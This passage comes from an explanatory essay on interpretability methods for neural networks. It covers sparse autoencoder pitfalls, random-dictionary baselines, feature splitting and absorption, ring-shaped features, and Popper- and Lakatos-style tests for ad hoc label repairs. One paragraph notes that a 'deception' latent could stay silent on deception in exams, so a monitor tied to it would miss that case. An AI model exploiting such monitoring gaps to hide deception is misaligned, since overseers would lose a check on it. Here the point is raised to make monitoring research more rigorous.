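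An edit can change the output as expected even when the network wasn't using the edited direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues in which a direction combines two parts. One part, **u**, tracks the concept, but later parts of the network don't use it. The other part, **v**, affects the output but is normally inactive. Suppose the component along the combined direction is copied from an input with the concept, where **u** is 1 and **v** is 0, into an input where both are 0. Both then become 0.5 in the second input, and the output changes because **v** is now active, through a route that the network wasn't using. This is a good reason to check that an edit keeps activations close to those that occur naturally, and to trace which later units respond.

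### A matching direction that never fires

In experiments with known features, researchers often count a feature as recovered if some latent's direction is close enough to it. Bal shows that this isn't sufficient, because the direction belongs to the decoder, which rebuilds the layer, while the encoder determines whether the latent fires.

Bal trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. The better SAE had a closely matching latent for every feature, but two of those latents never fired when their feature was present, despite absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In both cases, the toy network had stored two features in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned one latent for the line, and since latents can't be negative, it fired for only one of the two features.

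Subtracting such a latent has no effect on the second feature, because there is nothing to subtract. But adding the negative of the latent's direction raised the second feature strongly, with little effect on the others. The latent would therefore be good for steering that feature, even though it would be useless for monitoring it. As an easy first check, Bal recommends running inputs that contain the feature and counting how often the latent fires.

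The abstract of Bal's audit reports that up to 77% of recovered features in a deliberately degraded SAE have latents that never fire. That figure represents 17 of 22 matches, but Bal identifies only one of the 17 as passing the usual threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.90. When Bal retrained the SAEs under stricter controls, three of the 18 features that passed in the degraded SAE had latents that never fired.

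A small test on GPT-2 gave a similar result. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts, estimated a direction for each and looked for the nearest latent in a published SAE. Only seven concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and the latent matched to one of them never fired. One latent was the nearest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The dictionary may not have separated these concepts, or, as Bal acknowledges, the estimated directions may be poor.

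### Comparing trained dictionaries with random ones

With known features, researchers can also test whether SAEs find the right pieces. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features active at once. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and sparsity level.

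When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

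A dictionary is therefore most likely to miss a neuron's rarer cases, and its reconstruction score can still be good when it does. The exact percentages may not carry over to real models. The synthetic data had one active feature for every five dimensions. The team's main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a language model, used about 160 latents for 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14, which would leave less interference. But nobody knows how many features are active in that model.

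For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In the second, they can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the third, the encoder directions stay random, so training can adjust only the threshold at which each latent fires and what it adds to the reconstruction.

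The baselines scored almost as well as trained SAEs on automated labelling (0.87 versus 0.90). This score measures how accurately a language model can use a latent's label to predict which texts activate that latent. The next table gives other results for one design in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. "Probing" is the accuracy of detecting a concept from the single best latent, where chance is 0.5. "Editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country that Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

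| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, use the best baseline for each measure. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing.

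The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a direction can learn to match a real feature far better than chance while staying this close to its start. In the versions with random decoders, the encoder still learns when each latent should fire, which may be enough to make the latent easy to label. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on automated labelling, where guessing would score 0.5.

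Even so, if a dictionary with mostly random directions can score 0.87, a similar score doesn't show that a trained dictionary has found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data, using several random seeds, and comparing each measure separately. Someone decomposing a neuron could also repeat the whole search in the baseline dictionaries. If those also contain a plausible cat latent and car latent, finding such a pair in the trained dictionary means little.

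Another control is to train the SAE on a language model with random weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work that did this and found average interpretability scores similar to those for trained models in several settings. Since the random models had learned nothing, their scores must have reflected structure in the text or in the method.

### Whether SAEs can beat simple baselines

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they are replying to a different criticism. In the 2025 AxBench benchmark, SAEs did worse than several simple methods at steering a model to write about a chosen concept. Jørgensen and Hansen thought poor labels and settings were partly to blame.

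They relabelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A latent got the label "baseball" if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They also screened for latents with a direct effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. They then chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

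The selected latents came close to LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the model's weights, but did worse than asking the model to include the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal. It shows that better selection and labelling can make a dictionary much more useful. It doesn't answer Korznikov and colleagues, because it doesn't test whether a partly random dictionary would do as well with the same selection and labelling.

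Comparisons on other tasks are less favourable. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, steering a model towards a chosen language scored 84.5 with a direction computed from the difference between average activations, and 42.3 with the SAE version of that method. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding SAEs to a collection of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve on the classifiers alone.

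When the cases a neuron responds to are already known, there is a simpler alternative to learning a dictionary. To get a cat direction, for example, one can average the layer's activations on cat pictures and subtract the average on other pictures. A dictionary has to offer something more, such as a case nobody had thought to look for.

### Different seeds and dictionary sizes

SAE training starts from random values, and Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work showing that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. If "cat head" and "car front" account for a neuron in one dictionary, they should also do so in dictionaries trained from different seeds. Besides having matching labels, the latents should have similar directions, fire on the same inputs and make similar contributions to the neuron.

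Stable pieces can still be wrong, because training can produce the same mistake every time if the objective rewards it. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that recurrence alone does not validate a latent's meaning.

Changing the size of the dictionary reveals more. A larger SAE often divides one latent from a smaller SAE into several, which is called feature splitting. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "mathematics" latent that becomes separate latents for algebra, geometry and other branches. A neuron that responds to mathematical text might appear to have one component in a small dictionary and ten in a large one.

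There are two main explanations for why a larger dictionary splits a feature. The network may store many similar features close together, which the smaller dictionary merged because it had too few entries. If so, the finer division is preferable. Bricken and colleagues conjectured this explanation when they first described splitting. Alternatively, the network may store a few general features, and the larger dictionary uses its spare entries for common combinations of them. In that case, the larger dictionary has fragmented the network's own features.

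According to Jin and colleagues, Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that the narrower latents keep directions similar to that of the broad latent. This finding fits both explanations, since combinations that share an ingredient would also have similar directions.

The second explanation is plausible because of how SAEs count sparsity. Suppose a broad feature has strength 3 on four inputs, and another feature, at right angles to it, has strength 4 on only the last of them. A dictionary could keep the two apart, or it could learn a latent for the combination, which has strength √(3² + 4²) = 5.

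| Dictionary | Broad latent on the four inputs | Other latent on the four inputs | Total activation | Latents active on the last input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Combination | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 14 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the layer perfectly, but penalising total activation favours the combination, and so does limiting how many latents can be active at once. Jin and colleagues prove that this holds generally for both kinds of training when reconstruction is equally good.

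To fix this, they add a penalty computed across inputs. It treats each latent's activations on a batch as a vector and adds up the lengths of the vectors for latents with similar directions. In the example, the penalty is √36 + 4 = 10 for the separate features and √27 + 5, or about 10.2, for the combination, so the separate features are now preferred. The guarantee depends on the broad feature being strong and common enough compared with the other one, which was true for 88.1% of the relevant pairs in their trained SAEs. They report less splitting with no loss of reconstruction quality.

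A researcher with an existing dictionary can check whether a narrow latent's direction is close to a weighted sum of a few other latents' directions. In the example, the combined direction is exactly 0.6 times the broad direction plus 0.8 times the other. The downstream test for a union also applies here, with algebra and geometry as the two cases.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, add that a useful piece may be a combination of latents. If one latent fires on tigers and cars and another on tigers and lions, the two fire together only on tigers. Such combinations cannot isolate every concept, because each ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so the inputs on which several fire together form a region with no dents or holes. If terriers lie in the middle of the other dogs, no such combination can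 pick out "dogs except terriers". Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting can reduce polysemanticity but is not a universal solution.

### When a broad latent goes silent

With the combination in the table, the broad latent is inactive on the last input, even though the broad feature is still present at strength 3. This side effect is called feature absorption because the narrow latent has absorbed part of what the broad one would otherwise represent.

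Jin and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with "S" that fails to fire on "short" and "small", because latents for those words fire instead. Its label would have high precision but disappointing recall. A researcher might redescribe it as "words starting with S, except *short* and *small*", which would fit the latent better but would be a strange thing for the network to represent. The exceptions come from the dictionary, so "words starting with S" may be a correct label for the feature in the network.

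If absorption explains the missed inputs, they should fall into a few narrow groups, each with its own active latent whose direction overlaps with the broad latent's. On "short", the layer's activations should still contain the broad direction. Subtracting the "short" latent should also remove some of the model's information about the first letter, which wouldn't happen if that latent represented only the word's meaning.

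If these tests succeed, the repair is to keep the broad label and treat the narrow latents as further evidence of the same feature. This matters a lot for monitoring, because a "deception" latent might not activate on deception in exams if that combination is common enough to get its own latent. An alarm connected to the broad latent would then miss it. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, information can be present even when its latent is inactive.

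Absorption can be hard to distinguish from the opposite features in Bal's audit because in both cases a latent doesn't activate when its feature is present. In absorption, a narrower latent activates instead and supplies the broad feature's contribution. With opposite features, the inactive latent points in the opposite direction from its feature, which one can see by comparing directions before running any inputs.

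### Features that form a circle

So far, every feature has had one direction and a strength, but some features seem to need more than one dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the months of the year form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B, a language model, and so do the days of the week. The model's predictions depend on these rings, because moving an activation around one changes which month or day the model predicts.

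A standard SAE has to cover the ring with separate directions. If only one latent can be active at a time and the ring has a radius of 1, 12 evenly spaced latents leave a maximum error of sin 15°, or about 0.26. Reducing the maximum error to 0.1 takes 32 latents. The number of latents depends on the accuracy required in training, so it isn't evidence of how many concepts the network has.

If two latents can be active at once, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point exactly. But a point halfway between "up" and "right" takes 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 in total activation, while a latent pointing straight at it would take only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a penalty on total activation favours adding such directions even when the existing ones can already rebuild the feature. They don't claim that this second result holds for other ways of enforcing sparsity, such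 as TopK.

In Mistral-7B, 77 SAE latents responded to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the ring accounted for only 28% of the activation in that set. The label "month, by position in the year" would describe one variable that the model uses. But labels such as "March" and "early spring" might fit some of the latents well, and a neuron that responds to months could then look like a mixture of many features.

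A single neuron that encodes one axis of the ring would be confusing in another way. It might respond most to January, less to December and February, and not at all to July. A list of winter months would describe it fairly well, but the neuron would encode one coordinate of the position in the year, and a second neuron would be needed for the other.

Dalili and Mahdavi's method replaces single latents with small groups. Sparsity limits how many groups are active, but the coordinates inside a group can vary freely. One group kept all the months in a ring, in calendar order. In comparisons on GPT-2, the method reduced absorption for families of related concepts and predicted their members more accurately from a few coordinates. However, it reconstructed the activations less accurately than a standard SAE.

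To check for this problem, a researcher can take the latents that a neuron's cases fall into and plot the layer's activations in the space those latents span. A ring or smooth curve suggests one feature with several dimensions, especially if moving along it changes the output in order. Separate clumps with nothing between them suggest separate features. The 12 month names alone are too few for a good test, so it helps to include phrases such as "late March" that should fall between two months.

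### Latents that don't fit their own labels

Sometimes the pieces are no easier to label than the original neuron. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They could extract latents and use them for steering, but the steering depended heavily on layer, strength and context. They also found latents that activated in unexpected ways, and latents with similar themes that were hard to tell apart.

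If two latents behind a neuron have nearly the same label, the researcher can't say how they differ. A single steering demonstration is weak support for either label if steering works in one context and fails in another. Ronge and colleagues conclude that current methods are often not reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

Training a larger dictionary every time a latent has a bad label would be a mistake. A latent that fires on both "coffee" and "coffin" may be responding to their shared first four letters. Testing it on "coffer" and "espresso" to check this would take a minute.

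## Telling a justified repair from an ad hoc rescue

Philosophers of science call a change ad hoc if it removes a known failure but predicts nothing new. Rewording a bad label and training a larger dictionary to split the unit can both become ad hoc. A researcher who makes the same repair after every failure never has to admit being wrong about whether the unit was a mixture.

### Rescuing a theory

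In the early 19th century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not following the orbit Newton's laws implied. They kept the laws, proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 astronomers discovered Neptune. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports that Popper, a 20th-century philosopher of science, considered this a legitimate rescue because the added hypothesis led to a new prediction that could have failed. Exempting Uranus from Newton's laws would have removed the same failure without predicting anything new.

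In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper accepts an added hypothesis only if it makes the theory more testable, so that the theory rules out more than it did before. He also lets scientists change how they define a word, but they must do so openly and then re-examine the theory as if it were new.

This standard is hard to apply even to famous cases. Popper's example of a bad hypothesis was Fitzgerald and Lorentz's proposal that moving objects contract, which reconciled existing theory with an experiment that seemed to contradict it. He wrote that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences, but later admitted in a footnote that this was a mistake. He still used it to illustrate "degrees of adhocness" because it was less testable than special relativity.

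The philosopher Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, judges a series of theories instead of a single one. The series is progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions succeed. Otherwise it is degenerating. Finding more facts of the same kind doesn't count as progress, as when someone sees one white swan, proposes that all swans are white, and then finds only more white swans.

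Lakatos was also more patient with failure than Popper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he thought scientists could reasonably protect a theory's central claims, its "hard core", while revising the assumptions around them. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory, and Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein proposed his.

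### How both responses can become ad hoc

Suppose a researcher labels 4e:55 "sleek things" and then finds that it doesn't respond to kettles. Adding "except kettles" would only record the failure. The researcher could also retreat to a vaguer label, such as "smooth objects", or keep the word "sleek" and gradually stretch its meaning to cover boxy jeeps. That stretching would break Popper's rule against quietly changing how one uses a word.

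Lakatos studied a similar problem in mathematics. For many solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A picture frame breaks this rule, so we might restrict the rule to solids without holes. But if we keep excluding counterexamples, the rule eventually covers only the solids that obey it, which makes it true but empty. The label "cats, cars and anything else that activates this neuron" is empty in the same way, because it fits whatever activates the neuron. Restricting the rule can also exclude solids that obey it, such as a cube with a square hole drilled through it, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions.

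Decomposition can fail in the same way if superposition becomes a hard core that researchers won't question. They can blame a mixed latent on a dictionary that is too small, fragmented latents on one that is too large, and a silent latent on feature absorption. Each explanation is sometimes correct, but if one is always available, no dictionary could ever be evidence against the claim that the network stores the unit's cases as separate features.

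Feature absorption is a good explanation because researchers can test it by checking whether narrower latents fire on the inputs the original latent missed. "The dictionary was too small" becomes testable if the researcher states in advance how large a dictionary should separate the cases and which later units should use the new latents. Adding a latent for each exception without such a prediction is no better than adding "except kettles" to the label.

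### New predictions that succeed

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, trained on data in which every doctor is male and no man has another job. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine article "el". The labels "doctor" and "male" fit the training data equally well, but the model infers a person's gender from their profession only if "doctor" is the correct label.

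New cases can separate these labels, along with two others that someone might propose as repairs:

| Label | Male nurse | Female doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Silent | Fires |
| Male | Fires | Silent |
| Doctor or male | Fires | Fires |
| Male doctor | Silent | Silent |

Suppose a researcher labels a neuron "doctor" and then finds that it fires on a male nurse. The researcher could account for this result by changing the label to "doctor or male", or to just "male". Testing the neuron on a female doctor would help decide between these repairs, because it should fire on her under the first label but not under the second.

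However, the criterion can reject a correct repair. In the toy network from *Towards Monosemanticity*, the neuron fires on A or B, so "A or B" is the right label, but once someone has tried all four possible inputs, there is nothing left to predict. A successful prediction can also be too easy to support a repair. "Cats or cars" correctly implies that 4e:55 will fire on another cat, but "cats" implies the same thing.

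Lee and colleagues rate four families of interpretability methods and conclude that none yet meets all three of their standards. They judge that SAEs fail the reproducibility standard but might meet the other two.

### Data that did not shape the label

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls a theory's consequence an accommodation if people had already verified it when they constructed the theory. Predictivism is the view that predicted evidence supports a theory more strongly than accommodated evidence does.

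Whether the evidence came before the theory may matter less than how the researcher used it. Lakatos accepted an amendment from the philosopher Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count as novel if the theory was not devised to explain it. On this view, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit supports general relativity, although astronomers already knew about it. By the same reasoning, old recordings of a unit's activations can test a new label if the person or model that wrote the label didn't use them.

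Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, connect the problem to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the sample as well as real patterns. They suggest that accommodating known data is defective only when nothing guards against overfitting. On this view, testing on held-out inputs is one safeguard among several, and a penalty for complexity is another.

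Held-out inputs also lose their value if the researcher keeps using them to choose between labels. Suppose a useless label has a 5% chance of passing a test. If someone tries 20 such labels and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A label that passes then needs another test on inputs that weren't used to select it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's pretraining, takes this precaution with whole training runs. It reserves three runs for later predictions, which the researchers have not evaluated, inspected or plotted.

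### A charge for added complexity

Information theory gives one way to check whether a longer label is worth having. The invented unit fires on 100 of 1,000 pictures: 45 cat faces, 45 car fronts and 10 others. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the pictures, and the sender must tell the receiver which ones fire the unit. A good label shortens the message because both can use it to sort the pictures into those that match and those that don't.

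If a fraction p of a group fires the unit, the average cost per picture in bits is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when half the pictures fire the unit and zero when all or none do. The total for all groups is

$$L = \sum_g n_g\,H\!\left(\frac{k_g}{n_g}\right)$$

where n_g is the number of pictures in group g and k_g is the number that fire the unit. For "cat faces or car fronts", this gives 100 × 0.469 + 900 × 0.088, or about 126 bits. The table leaves out the cost of stating the label itself, and adds "smooth objects" as a vaguer alternative to "sleek things".

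| Label | Matching pictures that fire | Other pictures that fire | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 of 1,000 | 469 |
| Smooth objects | 95 of 400 | 5 of 600 | 358 |
| Cat faces | 45 of 50 | 55 of 950 | 327 |
| Sleek things | 90 of 200 | 10 of 800 | 276 |
| Cat faces or car fronts | 90 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 126 |

Changing the label from "sleek things" to "smooth objects" raises recall from 90% to 95% but adds 82 bits, because the vaguer label also matches many pictures that don't activate the unit. A label that matched every picture would save no bits.

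Adding "or car fronts" to "cat faces" saves about 200 bits. The extra words take only about 110 bits to send, even if the sender spells them out at eight bits per character, so the longer label is justified.

The ten leftover pictures are different because naming them in the label would not meaningfully reduce the total. They account for 79 of the remaining 126 bits, which the sender could remove by naming them. But picking out one of 900 pictures takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits, so naming all ten takes about 98 and raises the total from 126 to 145 bits. A more efficient code that ignores the order of the names would need about 76 bits, plus a few more to state how many there are, which roughly breaks even. Naming exceptions just moves the same information from the message into the label, and it gives no basis for predicting anything about a new picture.

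Decomposition also adds bits to the description. A dictionary entry for a layer of 512 neurons contains 512 numbers, which take 4,096 bits at eight bits each. A new latent for the ten leftover pictures could save at most 79 bits for this neuron, so it would be worth adding only if it also helped explain many other neurons or inputs.

Like F1, however, code length depends only on which pictures match the label and which ones activate the unit, so it can't distinguish a list label from a decomposition. Separate "cat" and "car" features together pick out the same pictures as "cat faces or car fronts", so the code length is 126 bits for both explanations. It would also be 126 bits for an unnamed single property that picked out the same 100 pictures. The explanations differ in what they imply about other neurons and later layers, which the message doesn't encode. The number of bits needed to state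 a label also depends on the language, since a language with one word for "cat or car" would make the list look simpler.

### Comparing the result with randomised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

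*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It proposes applying the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies. If T measures how well the explanation fits, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised copies with } T \geq T_{\text{trained}}}{B+1}$$

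For example, suppose an automated search finds a second clause for a label and saves 200 bits. The researcher repeats the entire search for the corresponding neuron in 99 randomised copies, and three of the searches save at least as much. The p-value is then (1 + 3)/100, or 0.04. With as few as 20 copies, the p-value can still fall below 0.05, since its smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

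The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than random guessing on every layer of BERT. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

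The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what training adds, and the result depends on which parts of the model the researcher randomises. In a test on place names, the researchers kept a model's trained word representations and randomised only the later layers. Location was already partly readable from the word representations, but the trained model's final layers still did significantly better than the random ones.

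Beating randomised networks is a fairly weak test of a label. The dog-head unit would probably pass whether researchers labelled it "dog head in any pose" or split it into left-facing and right-facing heads. Simplicity may not decide between the two descriptions either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work in which many incompatible circuits remained after researchers had selected for both accuracy and minimal size.

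### Numerical bars set in advance

A researcher who decides what counts as success after seeing the result can nearly always succeed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, therefore set four numerical criteria for success before analysing a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. One criterion limited how far the model's outputs could differ from those of a proposed explanation, and the measured difference was 1.74 times that limit. McCann reported this as a near miss instead of weakening the claim, and traced most of it to the output that counts how deeply the brackets are nested.

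Another bar required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of altering parts of the network. The planned prediction method, attribution patching, extrapolates from how the output responds to a tiny change. It produced negative correlations in three of five training runs, and its best result was 0.585. Without a bar, a researcher could easily have presented that best run as encouraging.

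McCann then switched to another method, integrated gradients, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. But this method's prediction equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors, so it was bound to pass the threshold. McCann acknowledges that this pass is trivial. A fixed threshold offers little protection if the researcher can change the quantity it applies to. The more demanding test used one training run to predict the effects in four others, where the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

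McCann proposed that this failure occurs because different runs compute the same function in rotated coordinates. If so, a single rotation should let an SAE trained on one run reconstruct the activations of another. Without the rotation, the SAE did worse than always predicting the average activation, but with it the SAE explained about 98% of the variance in the small model.

Random noise with matching mean and covariance scored 94% to 98%, so good reconstruction needed little more than the right overall spread of activations. This makes the result less like the discovery of Neptune than it first appears. A stricter check measured how well the firing of individual latents correlated across runs. The rotation raised those correlations from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74, which only partly supports the hypothesis.

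*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) shows why researchers should also choose their analysis in advance. It compares the conclusions of different defensible analyses of the same model and task. Two randomly chosen analyses disagreed 73% of the time, above the study's preset threshold of 20%. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour was located in early layers, and the next most common was that it was in late layers. For a badly labelled unit, the choices to make in advance include the activation cut-off, the clustering method and the dictionary size.

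One objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) considers this objection for steering, where the right threshold may vary by application. It proposes shared minimum practices instead of universal cut-offs, with an estimate of the added uncertainty when a study can't follow them. For a single unit, the intended use can determine the threshold. If the operator of a cat alarm can accept one in ten alarms being false, the label needs a precision of at least 0.9.

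Meeting a numerical threshold also doesn't test the assumptions behind a causal claim. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal language in interpretability, argues that researchers should list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. Someone who subtracts a "cat" latent might test the assumption that the edit works through the route the network normally uses.

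### Revising concepts during exploration

The strictest version of these rules would make it hard to discover anything unexpected. Olah and colleagues could not have registered a prediction about high-low frequency detectors before they had the concept, which they formed while puzzling over microphones and hummingbird feathers. Lakatos's examples also support patience. For nearly three centuries after Copernicus, astronomers failed to observe the small shifts in the stars' positions that a moving Earth implies, and they were right to keep the theory.

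*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this point and exempts exploratory work from its framework because it generates hypotheses instead of testing them. The exemption ends when a researcher presents the new concept as established. Olah and colleagues were free to invent "high-low frequency detector" after seeing the photographs, but the better evidence for it came from artificial patterns that contained none of the objects in those photographs.

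*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), a study of AI agents facing unanswerable questions, records such changes in a useful way, separating decisions made before any data existed, after some data but before the relevant data, and after the relevant data. It also reports that one margin of five percentage points was set after the estimate was known, so readers should treat it as a descriptive convention.

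Most label repairs belong in the middle group, because the researcher has seen the misfit but not the new inputs. Such a repair still counts as a test if, before measuring the unit's responses to those inputs, the researcher writes down the new label, what its words cover and which results would count against it. If the researcher then changes the label or the activation cut-off to fit the responses, the result is exploratory again and must be tested on another set of inputs.

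The failures should stay on the record. *Natural Ungrokking* lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and never counts an unscoreable prediction as a pass or a failure. It also reports that two of its seven applicable "hard falsifiers", results designated in advance as decisive evidence against a hypothesis, occurred. If the fourth label for 4e:55 passes a test that a useless label would pass 5% of the time, readers need to know about the first three, because four useless labels would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one pass.
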